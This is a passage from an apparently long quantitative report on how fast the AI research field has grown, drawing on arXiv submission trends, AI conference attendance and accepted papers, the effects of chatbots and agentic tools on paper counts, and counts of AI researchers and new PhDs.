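If the share was 19% in 2012, adoption alone explains the whole rise, even if computer scientists wrote no more papers than before. That is an extreme case, since the bibliographic databases show growth in AI papers over the same years. In the middle row, other causes account for growth of 9.5% a year, close to the database figures. The assumption about 2017 is the weakest, because researchers at leading machine learning conferences posted to arXiv more readily than most computer scientists. If the real shares were lower in both years, the effect of adoption depends on their ratio, which could be larger or smaller than assumed.

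Counting neural network papers on arXiv gives a second estimate of growth that doesn't rely on NeurIPS. Lampo, Mancarella and Piga (2020), in *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms*, searched the titles and abstracts of all arXiv papers for "neural network" and found 113 papers in 2008 and 4,575 in 2017, which is growth of 51% a year. Monthly submissions to the whole site roughly doubled, from 4,970 in January 2008 to 10,332 in December 2017. The share of arXiv papers about neural networks rose slightly in 2010 and sharply from 2014.

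The 113 arXiv papers from 2008 were a tiny part of the neural network literature. Bianchini and colleagues' Web of Science totals for China and the United States alone come to about 3,400 papers a year in the 2000s. Their growth rates of roughly 10% to 20% a year would multiply the literature by 2.4 to 5.2 from 2008 to 2017, whereas the number of papers on arXiv multiplied by 40. The remaining factor of 8 to 17 accounts for 56% to 77% of arXiv's growth on a logarithmic scale.

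Most of that difference probably comes from wider adoption of arXiv. Researchers changing topics can't explain it, because those who moved to neural networks would raise the Web of Science count too. But Web of Science misses many conference papers, so the literature was probably growing faster than 20% by the end. "Over half" is a fair summary of both estimates, with a wide margin of error.

This also helps explain why computer science grew fastest on arXiv before 2011. When very few researchers use a site, a few new users can double its submissions. This source of growth runs out as the share of researchers using the site nears its ceiling, which is consistent with the slowdown to 14% a year between 2019 and 2022. But the pandemic also disrupted submissions in those years, so the slowdown is not conclusive evidence for this explanation.

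### All of arXiv since 2010

Contaldi's study, dated October 2026, covers submissions in every subject. He modelled the logarithm of the monthly total with this equation, slightly simplified here:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + Σ cⱼ·max(0, t − τⱼ) + month effect + w·ln W(t) + error

N is the number of submissions in a month and t is time in years. With only the first two terms, the model is a steady exponential with slope b. Each τⱼ is a date at which the slope changes by cⱼ, so the line can bend but not jump. The month effect accounts for seasonal swings. W is the number of weekdays in the month, which matters because authors submit fewer papers at weekends.

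He placed two bends in advance, at April 2020 and April 2021, to account for the pandemic. He then tried every month as the date of a further bend and compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra bends. He also recalculated the scores to allow for the similarity between neighbouring months, which makes them weaker evidence than independent observations.

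A single exponential with growth of 9.0% a year fits total arXiv submissions from January 2010 to November 2022. This fit does not rule out a break in 2012, during the deep learning transition, because Contaldi searched for new bends only in the period after the pandemic. Total growth is also insensitive to changes in computer science, which supplied roughly a tenth of all submissions in 2011. A jump of ten percentage points in the field's growth would have raised total growth by only about one point.

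A single extra bend fits best at the turn of 2022–2023, after which arXiv grew by about 16% a year. Adding it improves the BIC by 83, or by 52 with the stricter calculation. With two bends, the first moves back to mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second falls between December 2025 and February 2026. Contaldi thinks the first cannot be separated from the recovery after the pandemic. The second improves the BIC by another 41, or 25 with the stricter calculation, and remains when September 2026, the record month, is excluded.

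| January–September | Growth of all arXiv submissions over the same months a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.2% |
| 2024 | 18.2% |
| 2025 | 16.6% |
| 2026 | 30.0% |

Between 1997 and 2022, yearly growth averaged 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points. Growth in 2024 and 2025 was high but not extraordinary, whereas the 2026 figure is four standard deviations above the average.

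The two accelerations came from different subjects. From January 2022 to November 2025, papers with any computer science listing grew by 24% a year and all others by 8.1%. After that, papers outside computer science were 17% above their trend, and those in computer science were only 5.5% above theirs. There was no surge in cs.AI or cs.CL. The evidence for one in cs.LG is weak, because including it improves the BIC by 8 and the best-fitting date is June 2026, the last month that Contaldi's search allowed.

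### Chatbots and papers per researcher

Researchers began using chatbots to help write papers in late 2022. Any extra papers they finish as a result raise the number of submissions without an increase in research effort.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the use of large language models from changes in word frequencies in 1,121,912 papers published between January 2020 and September 2024. Text modified by these models was most common, and spread fastest, in computer science, and was less common in mathematics. It was also more common among authors who post often, in crowded research areas and in shorter papers. The link with frequent posting is consistent with chatbots raising output, but prolific authors may simply be more inclined to use new tools.

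Kusumegi and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure directly how these models affect researchers' output. They tracked the monthly preprints of 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024 and dated an author's adoption of the models to the first preprint that a detector flagged as containing machine-written text. They then compared output before and after adoption with the output of authors who had not adopted the models. On arXiv, adoption was associated with a 36.2% increase in output.

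*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a serious objection by Renault and colleagues. The more papers somebody submits, the more chances the detector has to flag one, so the "adoption" date tends to fall in a productive spell. The same method produced a similar increase in simulations where the tools had no effect. The 36% increase may therefore be largely an artefact, although the objection does not settle whether chatbots help.

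Contaldi avoids this problem by using calendar dates instead of a detector. He concludes that chatbots had no detectable effect on the number of papers outside computer science, since the 8.1% growth there was close to arXiv's historical 9%. But the 9% includes computer science. If the whole site grew by 9% a year from 2013 to 2018 while computer science grew by 22%, everything else must have grown by only about 6%. Growth outside computer science may therefore have risen by two percentage points after 2022. That would be consistent with Kusumegi's estimate. If a quarter of authors each wrote 36% more, total output would rise by 9%, or about three points a year over three years. Recovery from the pandemic could explain the rise equally well.

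In computer science, it is even harder to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of chatbots. Contaldi attributes the field's 24% growth to the expansion of AI research. But some of that growth could come from AI researchers each writing more, and their text shows the heaviest use of chatbots.

Survey papers are obvious candidates for machine writing because they summarise other research and need no experiments. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) examines 10,063 computer science surveys posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 and finds that their growth accelerated around 2022–2023. The share that scored high on a detector of machine-written text rose from about 3.6% in late 2022 to 6.2% at the end of 2023. Most new surveys still did not look machine-written, and the boom in AI gave people plenty of new work to survey.

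### Agents and the surge of 2026

The bend at the end of 2025 followed the release of agentic tools, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can write and run the code for an analysis and then draft the paper. Contaldi used one for his own study, and it retrieved the data, did the statistics and wrote a first draft in under four hours. He thinks this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

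Mathematics changed the most. In September 2025 arXiv received 3,945 mathematics papers without a computer science listing, and in September 2026 it received 8,203. Contaldi split this growth into three parts:

ln(growth in papers) = ln(growth in distinct authors) + ln(growth in papers per author) − ln(growth in authors per paper)

The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, which accounts for 67% of the increase in papers. Papers per author rose from 1.11 to 1.27, which accounts for another 18%. The remaining 15% came from smaller teams, as the average number of authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09.

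Most of the 67% increase in authors must come from existing mathematicians submitting more often, perhaps with some newcomers from outside the profession, since the number of mathematicians did not grow that much in a year. The figures cover only September, and most mathematicians post nothing in a given month. Someone who goes from one paper a year to two is about twice as likely to appear in that month's count, so the count of authors can rise even if the number of mathematicians stays the same.

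The differences between subjects also suggest that the tools caused the surge. It was large in mathematics and theoretical physics, where a person can do all the work at a desk, but in experimental particle physics growth slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics. Contaldi says he can't identify which papers involved agents, and that some unrelated change in the theoretical subjects could have produced the same pattern, though he knows of none.

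Paper counts after late 2025 are therefore no longer a usable measure of the number of machine learning researchers, even though cs.LG shows no clear break. In mathematics, papers per researcher changed within months by more than the number of researchers changes in several years. A similar change in machine learning could be hidden by the field's already fast growth, or could have started earlier and become part of the trend from which Contaldi measures departures.

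arXiv has also begun to change what it lets in. At the end of October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey and position papers that no journal or conference had yet peer-reviewed. That rule removes papers from the AI categories in exactly the months when other subjects surged, and it may be one reason why cs.AI and cs.CL did not surge with them. From 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter in every subject to two new papers a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written work.

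The second limit has had little visible effect so far. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 submissions that month, 14% more than in the whole of October 2025. At most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers could have broken the limit, because the rest had no author with three or more papers that month.

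## Attendance at NeurIPS, ICML and other AI conferences

Conference attendance counts people instead of papers, so it doesn't rise when each researcher writes more, with or without AI tools. The records also go back further than arXiv's, because AI conferences were already drawing thousands of people in the 1980s. But many researchers stay at home, some of those who come are not researchers, and a full venue can't admit more people however fast the field grows. As with papers, several things can change at once:

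attendance = researchers × share who attend + other attendees

Conference attendance can double even if the field does not grow. In a field of 20,000 researchers, if 10% attend the main conference along with 500 recruiters and other visitors, attendance is 2,500. If 20% attend the next year along with 1,000 visitors, attendance is 5,000.

### NeurIPS since 2010

In the fact sheet for its 2025 conference, NeurIPS (2025) lists attendance for every year since 2010.

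| Year | Place | Attendance | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Vancouver | 1,354 | |
| 2011 | Granada | 1,452 | +7% |
| 2012 | Lake Tahoe | 1,676 | +15% |
| 2013 | Lake Tahoe | 1,994 | +19% |
| 2014 | Montreal | 2,581 | +29% |
| 2015 | Montreal | 3,852 | +49% |
| 2016 | Barcelona | 5,231 | +36% |
| 2017 | Long Beach | 8,008 | +53% |
| 2018 | Montreal | 8,648 | +8% |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 | +50% |
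| 2020 | Virtual | 22,823 | +76% |
| 2021 | Virtual | 17,091 | −25% |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 | −10% |
| 2023 | New Orleans | 16,382 | +6% |
| 2024 | Vancouver (hybrid) | 19,756 | +21% |
| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | about 26,382 | +34% |

Attendance grew by 11% a year from 2010 to 2012, 34% a year from 2012 to 2019 and 12.5% a year from 2019 to 2025. Growth picked up gradually after the ImageNet result and was fastest between 2014 and 2017, when it averaged 46% a year. That delay is consistent with people needing a year or two to move into the field.

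The rate for 2012–2019 is the most reliable of the three. The earlier rate is based on only three conferences, held on two continents, and travel costs may have affected who came. The later rate spans the pandemic. Attendance rose by three quarters when the conference went online in 2020, fell by a third over the next two years, and then grew by 20% a year from 2022 to 2025.

If NeurIPS attendance had kept growing at its 2010–2012 rate, it would have reached about 6,700 in 2025. Actual attendance was nearly four times that, but well below the roughly 75,000 it would have reached at the 2012–2019 rate. This looks more like a temporary burst of growth than a lasting change in the growth rate, though any formal test has to decide how to treat the pandemic years.

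The counts are slightly inconsistent. For 2025, the fact sheet lists about 24,500 people in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online, which add up to 27,329, or 947 more than the stated total. NeurIPS (2020) first put attendance at that year's virtual conference at 22,011, about 800 below the figure in the later list. Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017) reports 2,000 more registrations than in 2016, but the official series shows an increase of almost 2,800. Discrepancies of this size can distort the growth rate for a single year, but they hardly affect rates over longer periods. For example, using the higher total for 2025 raises growth since 2019 from 12.5% to 13.2% a year.

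### NeurIPS before 2010

The two years of slow growth before 2012 are a short baseline. If NeurIPS had grown by 34% a year in earlier decades and paused around 2010, the rapid growth after 2012 would have been a return to normal.

NeurIPS attendance could not have grown by 34% a year between the first meeting, in Denver in 1987, and 2010, because that would mean fewer than two people attended the first meeting. Even growth of 11% a year would mean only about 120 attended. In *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, the founding program chairman recalls a "huge hit" with invited speakers, talks, posters and a volume of proceedings, so the real number was almost certainly higher. If 300 people came, growth up to 2010 averaged 6.8% a year, and if 600 came, it averaged 3.6%.

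NeurIPS therefore grew at least three times as fast after 2012 as it had on average since its founding. A 23-year average could include a slump followed by a decade of fast growth, so it can't show exactly when the acceleration began.

### ICML and the other large conferences

Attendance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) grew similarly. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) puts it at about 6,400 in 2019, more than eight times the 2012 figure. As a rough estimate, ICML therefore had fewer than 800 attendees in 2012 and grew by at least 35% a year on average. The report says NeurIPS also grew more than eightfold, but this is based on an expected 2019 attendance of 13,500. Using the official figure of 13,000, the increase is 7.8-fold.

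ICML then grew much more slowly, averaging 3.8% a year from 2019 to 2025, when it had 8,000 attendees according to Stanford HAI. Attendance spiked in 2021, probably because the conference was virtual that year.

NeurIPS and ICML were the fastest-growing large conferences between 2012 and 2019, so AI conferences in general grew more slowly. According to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, six of the seven largest had a combined 27,396 attendees in 2018, after growing by an average of 21% a year since 2011. NeurIPS grew by 29% a year over that period, enough to double in less than three years, while the other five grew by about 18% a year, enough to double in just over four.

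Newer conferences grew even faster. Attendance at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which specialises in deep learning, was more than 15 times as high in 2019 as in 2014, an increase of over 70% a year. AI Index attributes this to the greater focus on deep learning and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A new conference can also grow by drawing people away from older ones, so its growth rate is a poor guide to the size of the field.

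A total across conferences avoids that problem. Stanford HAI's total for 2025 is 101,120 attendees, about a quarter of them at NeurIPS. Its text lists 16 conferences, but the figures in its charts add up to that total only with a seventeenth, the language conference ACL, which had about 6,330 attendees.

Changes to the list of conferences can look like growth in attendance. An earlier edition of the data, Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), covers only 13 conferences, so comparing its totals with the newer ones would show a false increase. The total also depends on which conferences meet that year. ICCV, a computer vision conference held only in odd-numbered years, added 7,730 attendees in 2025. People are counted once for each conference they attend, so if everyone went to two, the total would represent about 50,000 people.

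### The boom and bust of the 1980s

AI conferences had boomed once before. In the early 1980s, companies became interested in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates of around $1 billion in commercial investment in 1985.

The main American AI conference, run by what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), began in 1980. In a notice about a new conference format, AAAI recalled when its meetings had fewer than 1,000 attendees, and complained of overcrowded paper sessions and tutorials. About 5,100 people attended in 1986 (Stone, 1987, *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*). If the first meeting had fewer than 1,000 attendees, attendance grew by at least 31% a year over those six years, almost as fast as at NeurIPS from 2012 to 2019.

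Submissions grew faster. The 1986 conference received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984, or around 41% growth a year (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, 1986). It accepted 187 of them, or 23%, close to the acceptance rate at NeurIPS today.

The other main conference was the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which then met every other year. Stone reports that it drew about as many people as AAAI did in 1986. He dates that IJCAI meeting to 1987, but his article appeared in March 1987, so he probably meant the 1985 meeting. In 1988, AAAI had 5,588 paying attendees.

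The boom ended when companies found that expert systems were expensive to maintain, couldn't learn and failed on cases their rules didn't quite cover. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the boom raised attendance long enough to bring in substantial income. But in minutes from the early 1990s, AAAI's finance committee reported that exhibition revenue had "plummeted" as industry turned to other things, and that membership had declined for two years.

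Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached its low point around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. It had fully recovered by the early 2010s, when the field had spread from two conferences to about a dozen.

Recovery could therefore account for only a year or two of the growth after 2012. The 1986 peak is uncertain because IJCAI didn't meet that year. AI Index fills such gaps in its charts with the average of the meetings before and after, which would put the peak at around 10,000 attendees for the two conferences together. AI Impacts' figures imply about 7,300 attendees at its six large conferences in 2011. At their average growth rate, those six would have passed 10,000 in 2013, and by 2018 they had well over 20,000. NeurIPS didn't exist in 1986, so it had no earlier peak to recover.

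Attendance had been recovering for roughly a decade by 2012, before deep learning took over, so some of the later increase would probably have happened anyway.

AAAI and IJCAI were at the centre of the first boom but gained much less from the second. AAAI had about 6,290 attendees in 2025, only 13% more than in 1988. IJCAI had 2,370, less than half as many as in the mid-1980s. According to Communications of the ACM, neural network researchers had felt more comfortable elsewhere because researchers who wrote rules and logic by hand dominated AAAI.

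### Who came in 1988

AAAI published the occupations of its 1988 attendees. Research scientists made up 14%, and deans, professors and teachers another 8%. Engineers accounted for 13.2%, managers for 13%, and programmers and analysts for 10.5%. About a quarter of attendees don't appear under any listed occupation, because many left the question blank. Research scientists and academics were under 30% of those with a listed occupation. If the missing quarter had the same mix of jobs, at most about 1,650 research scientists and academics attended, which is roughly the total attendance at NeurIPS in 2012.

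Most of the people who came to AAAI in 1988 seem to have been there to use, buy or sell AI, although some of the engineers surely did research and the list doesn't include students. The conference had 96 vendors, and AAAI counted their staff separately from the paying attendees.

This helps to explain why attendance fell so far afterwards. *Between the Booms* finds no sign that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers, although grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. The number of researchers probably fell much less than attendance. If attendance exaggerates a bust, it probably exaggerates a boom too, so the number of researchers likely grew more slowly than the 34% a year at NeurIPS over the same years.

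### Recruiters and papers

Companies returned to the conferences as deep learning grew. In 2017 Synced described industry's growing role at NeurIPS, including corporate sponsorship. *Is there a future for large AI conferences?* (2026), an opinion post, argues that NeurIPS and ICML have largely turned into job fairs, where technology companies recruit aggressively and throw lavish parties.

Dividing attendance by the number of accepted papers gives one measure of how much of the audience comes for reasons other than presenting research. AAAI had about 27 attendees per accepted paper in 1986. NeurIPS had 12 in 2017, nine in 2019 and five in 2025. By this measure, NeurIPS today is much less of a trade fair than AAAI was in 1986, and has become less of one since 2017, even if the recruiters are more visible.

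The same thing has happened at other conferences. The table combines attendance figures from the AI Index, NeurIPS and Stanford HAI with counts of accepted papers from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. CVPR is the largest computer vision conference.

| | NeurIPS | ICML | CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance, 2019 | 13,000 | 6,400 | 9,227 |
| Attendance, 2025 | 26,382 | 8,000 | 9,380 |
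| Growth in attendance per year | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Accepted papers, 2019 | 1,428 | 767 | 1,293 |
| Accepted papers, 2025 | 5,286 | 3,402 | 2,862 |
| Growth in accepted papers per year | 24% | 28% | 14% |
| Attendees per accepted paper, 2019 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Attendees per accepted paper, 2025 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

CVPR accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2019 but had almost the same attendance. Researchers may have been writing more papers each, or fewer people may have come without a paper to present. Some authors may have stopped travelling, or venues may have run out of room. These explanations have different implications for the number of researchers, and the paper and attendance totals aren't enough to distinguish between them.

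### Venues, lotteries and virtual tickets

NeurIPS has run out of room at times. Tickets for the 2018 conference sold out within minutes, and attendance rose by only 8% that year. It rose by 50% the next year, when there was more space. The shortage of space held down growth in 2018 and inflated it in 2019, so the average annual growth over the two years, 27%, is a better guide to demand than either figure alone.

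In 2024 NeurIPS used a lottery to allocate places. Attendance grew by 21% that year and 34% in 2025, when the main conference was in San Diego and a second site opened in Mexico City. The second site did little to reduce demand for places in San Diego, since fewer than 2% of registrants went to Mexico City.

When a conference is full, attendance reflects the venue's capacity rather than how many people wanted to attend. This could make growth in demand after 2019 look slower than it was, and may partly explain why the burst of growth at NeurIPS appeared to end. The boom before 2018 is harder to explain this way, because a venue limit can't raise attendance.

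Virtual conferences remove the limit on attendance and spare participants the cost of flights and hotels. In 2020, when NeurIPS was virtual, it had about 5,400 more participants than if it had kept growing by 34%. Many of them presumably wouldn't have travelled to an ordinary conference. Growth rates that start or end in 2020 are therefore misleading. Attendance grew by 76% from 2019 to 2020, then shrank by 3.5% a year from 2020 to 2024.

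By 2025, virtual tickets had fallen to only about 9% of NeurIPS registrations. Excluding them, registrations have grown by about 11% a year since 2019, instead of 12.5%.

### Submissions and accepted papers

Venue size limits attendance but not submissions. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.5%). It needed 21,921 technical reviewers, about one per submission.

Conferences receive many more submissions than there are new papers, because authors often resubmit rejected papers to another conference. If every conference accepted a quarter of its submissions at random and authors kept trying until they succeeded, each paper would be submitted four times on average. With an acceptance rate of a third, the average would be three. A fall in the acceptance rate from a third to a quarter would therefore eventually raise total submissions by a third, even if the number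 of new papers stayed the same. The real effect is probably smaller, because some authors give up and a revised paper has a better chance than a new one.

Counts of accepted papers largely avoid this problem, because a paper normally appears at only one conference. *Topical Phase Transitions* counts the papers that five leading conferences accepted each year.

| Year | Accepted papers at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
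|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,445 |
| 2018 | 3,614 |
| 2019 | 5,438 |
| 2020 | 6,389 |
| 2021 | 7,875 |
| 2022 | 8,733 |
| 2023 | 12,121 |
| 2024 | 14,399 |
| 2025 | 19,800 |

The total number of accepted papers grew by 29.9% a year from 2017 to 2025. The growth rate changed little over that time, averaging 29% a year from 2017 to 2022 and 31% from 2022 to 2025. Splitting the series at 2021 instead gives 34% before and 26% after. *Topical Phase Transitions* describes growth as moderate until 2021 and noticeably faster from 2022 onwards, but the later years look faster mainly on a linear scale.

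This growth rate is far above that of conference papers in general, which was just under 5% a year from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's database figures. Leading conferences have taken a growing share of the field's papers, partly because their organisers chose to accept more. At NeurIPS, accepted papers grew by 29% a year from 2017 to 2025 and attendance by 16%. Neither the five-conference series nor the NeurIPS comparison covers the years before the deep learning transition.

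The fastest recent growth is in submissions to ICLR. According to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025), they rose from 4,955 for the 2023 conference to 7,304 for 2024, 11,672 for 2025 and 19,797 for 2026. The 2026 total was 70% higher than the 2025 total.

These numbers come from an anonymous post on a forum about peer review, not from ICLR. The post's counts of accepted papers for 2023 to 2025 differ by at most two from those in *Topical Phase Transitions*, so its figures for past years look accurate. But it also lists about 100,000 ICLR reviewers for 2026, or five per paper, which is more plausible as the number of reviews. The total of 19,797 is therefore provisional.

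If the figure in the October 2025 post is roughly right, the jump came before the surge that Contaldi found on arXiv at the turn of 2025–2026. Chatbots could have contributed, but the agentic tools released at the end of 2025 came too late to have done so. The number of researchers can't have grown by 70% in a year, so most of the extra submissions must have come from people already in the field, who may have written more papers, resubmitted rejected ones or chosen ICLR over another conference.

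## Counts of AI researchers and new PhDs

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so estimates of their number are based on papers, online profiles or degrees. A count of authors includes a doctor who supplied scans for one paper but excludes a company researcher who never publishes. A count of profiles can include that researcher, but also engineers who build products and do no research. Degree counts are the strictest because they include only people with formal training in the subject and count each person once, in the year of graduation.

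These methods give very different numbers for the same year. In 2019, 46,097 people posted an AI paper on arXiv for the first time, according to Tang and colleagues. NeurIPS had 13,000 attendees that year, and universities in the United States and Canada produced about 250 new AI PhDs.

Estimates of the total number of AI researchers also vary. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of gender differences among AI researchers, used a dataset of 78,066 people who have an AI-related tag on their Google Scholar profile and at least 100 citations. Stanford HAI uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies "AI authors and inventors" by their research, data repositories and models. The 2025 figures for 21 countries, excluding China, add up to about 523,000.

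| Source | Who counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints on arXiv | 1993–2019 | 157,856 |
| Tang and colleagues | Authors of more than five AI preprints | 1993–2019 | 18,897 |
| Tang and colleagues | First-time authors | 2019 | 46,097 |
| Ding and colleagues | Google Scholar profiles with an AI tag and 100 citations | About 2022 | 78,066 |
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors in 21 countries | 2025 | About 523,000 |
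| Stanford HAI | New AI PhDs, United States and Canada | 2024 | 442 |
| Stanford HAI | New PhDs in majors related to AI software, United States | 2024 | About 6,030 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 14 because they use different definitions. The smaller number covers computing PhDs for whom departments reported AI as the specialty. The larger one covers every PhD in a list of majors that includes computer programming and applied mathematics. An official code for AI degrees has existed since 2016, but very few American universities use it.

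For finding a break, though, it matters more whether a count's coverage changed around 2012 than whether its total is right.

### Distinct authors

Tang and colleagues used author identifiers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to match the names on 27 years of arXiv preprints to individual people. This step, called name disambiguation, can make the count too low by merging two people who share a name, or too high by counting one person twice if she publishes as both "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith".

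Merging namesakes into one researcher and splitting one researcher into several can both affect the trend. Merging becomes more common as a field grows, because a list of 100,000 names contains many more namesakes than a list of 1,000. Chinese names written in Roman letters are especially likely to be merged, since they lose the characters that tell many people apart. Splitting creates false newcomers, because the second version of a name seems to belong to someone who has never published before.

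Only 12% of the 157,856 authors had more than five AI preprints. Many of the others contributed to a paper or two and did little other AI research, but some had only just begun. Nearly three in ten authors first appeared in 2019, and few of them had time to write six preprints. Counting only authors with a minimum number of papers therefore excludes occasional authors but also makes recent growth look too slow.

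Established researchers also count as new authors when they first post on arXiv. In Tang and colleagues' charts, the arrival of new authors speeds up sharply from about 2010, among both influential and less influential authors. The acceleration began about two years before the ImageNet result, and adoption of arXiv probably explains part of it.

Even a perfect count of newcomers would react more strongly to a change in growth than the number of people at work. If a field starts the year with N researchers, grows at a rate g and loses a share d of its researchers each year, then

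newcomers = (g + d) × N

If 10% of the researchers in a field of 10,000 leave each year, the field needs 2,000 newcomers to grow by 10%. To grow by 25%, it needs 3,500, or 75% more. At the end of that year it has 12,500 researchers instead of 11,000, which is about 14% more. A jump in newcomers is therefore a useful early sign of a break in the growth trend, but it is much larger than the immediate change in research effort.

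A yearly count of everyone who published would avoid this problem. Küll's author totals from DBLP are closer to such a count, but they cover all of computer science.

### Online profiles

The Google Scholar dataset includes the year of each researcher's first paper, so it reaches back well before deep learning. A quarter of the researchers had been publishing for at least 20 years, half for at least 14 and three quarters for at least ten. Counting back from 2022, the number of them who had started publishing doubled between about 2002 and 2008, or 12% a year, and rose by half between 2008 and 2012, or 11% a year.

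These rates show no acceleration before the ImageNet result, and the data are a poor guide to the years after it, because new researchers need time to reach 100 citations. Ding and colleagues found that people who started after 2012 took 4.8 years on average, while earlier starters took 6.8. Part of that difference is an artefact, since slower researchers in the later group hadn't reached 100 citations yet. But a growing field also produces more citations, which makes a fixed threshold easier to reach.

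The dataset probably has too few people from the early years, which makes growth up to 2012 look faster than it was. Someone who left research in the 1990s is unlikely to have a Google Scholar profile. A person's first paper may also have been about physics or statistics, years before they moved to AI.

Zeki's data start in 2010, too late to give a useful baseline. They also include many people with little formal research training. In the United States, 42% of the authors and inventors hold a PhD, but in India, which has the second-largest number, only 19% do. Another 34% in India have only a bachelor's degree. Migration can also change national totals. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which slows American growth without reducing the number of researchers worldwide.

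### New AI PhDs since 2010

The Computing Research Association (CRA) runs the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of North American departments that award PhDs in computing. The survey goes back to about 1970. Stanford HAI uses it to track how many new AI PhDs take jobs in industry, academia or government each year.

| Year | New AI PhDs | To industry | To academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
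| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2011 | 134 | 64 | 63 | 48% |
| 2012 | 154 | 101 | 47 | 66% |
| 2013 | 132 | 74 | 51 | 56% |
| 2014 | 136 | 85 | 43 | 63% |
| 2015 | 123 | 77 | 42 | 63% |
| 2016 | 201 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2017 | 178 | 116 | 60 | 65% |
| 2018 | 238 | 162 | 73 | 68% |
| 2019 | 249 | 180 | 65 | 72% |
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2021 | 281 | 195 | 84 | 69% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
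| 2023 | 388 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The number of new AI PhDs fell by 4.4% a year from 2010 to 2015 and then grew by 15% a year until 2024. The apparent change in trend is uncertain because the numbers are small and 2015 was the lowest year. Growth was 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and 7.8% a year from 2010 to 2024.

Stanford HAI's series leaves out some new AI PhDs. It averages 144 a year for 2010 and 2011, while CRA's *Taulbee In-Depth* (2012) counts 715 for 2008–2011, or about 179 a year. The missing fifth are probably graduates whose departments didn't know where they had gone. Departments knew the employment of 79% of their graduates across all computing specialties, and applying that share to CRA's AI count gives 142 a year, close to Stanford HAI's average.

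CRA also had a separate category for robotics and computer vision, with another 249 PhDs in those four years. Stanford HAI's series appears to exclude them, so it might omit a student who wrote a thesis on recognising photographs, even though deep learning had its most famous early success in computer vision.

Taulbee's coverage is incomplete too. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that an average of 73% of American institutions respond. The US Survey of Earned Doctorates surveys graduates directly and has had response rates above 90% since 1957, so it is the better check on the total number of doctorates. According to CRA, the number of departments that answered Taulbee rose from 130 in 1995 to 188 in 2005, so some of the growth in its totals over that decade comes from better coverage.

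### The delay between starting and graduating

In its charts, *2003-2004 Taulbee Survey* (Zweben, 2005) allows five years between starting and finishing a PhD. On that basis, few students drawn in by the ImageNet result would have graduated before 2017 or 2018.

The largest jump in the series, from 123 PhDs to 201, came in 2016. That is too early for students drawn to graduate school by the ImageNet result to have graduated. The jump could reflect students already enrolled in 2012 who then chose AI for their thesis, or a change in which departments answered the survey, since a few large departments can shift totals this small. The 14% annual growth from 2017 to 2024 better fits the expected delay between starting a PhD and finishing it.

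Counts of new PhDs lag behind research activity because students do research long before they graduate. Enrolment reflects changes in activity sooner, but the available totals cover all computing subjects, not just AI.

The delay between admission and graduation is visible again in CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which compares departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025. These departments admitted 12.8% fewer new doctoral students but awarded 14.4% more doctorates, because the large groups admitted in the early 2020s were finishing. In CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, which follows 63 departments and schools that reported every year from 2020, the number of new computer science doctoral students peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and fell to 1,446 in 2025. With a five-year delay, the number of doctorates would peak around 2026 and could fall in the late 2020s even if interest in AI kept rising.

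Applications to computing PhD programmes at the same 63 departments and schools rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. Many people apply to several programmes, so there were fewer applicants than applications, but a lack of demand clearly didn't cause the fall in admissions. Universities can admit only as many students as they can supervise and pay, so the number of PhDs grows more slowly than interest in the field, as conference attendance does when venues are full.

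### PhDs before deep learning

The low numbers from 2010 to 2015 have an earlier cause. North American departments awarded 1,032 computing PhDs in 2004, fewer than the record of 1,113 in 1992. CRA's *2006-2007 Taulbee Survey* (2008) reports 1,775 in 2007, growth of 20% a year. Better coverage doesn't explain this rise, since the response rate fell from 83% to 79%.

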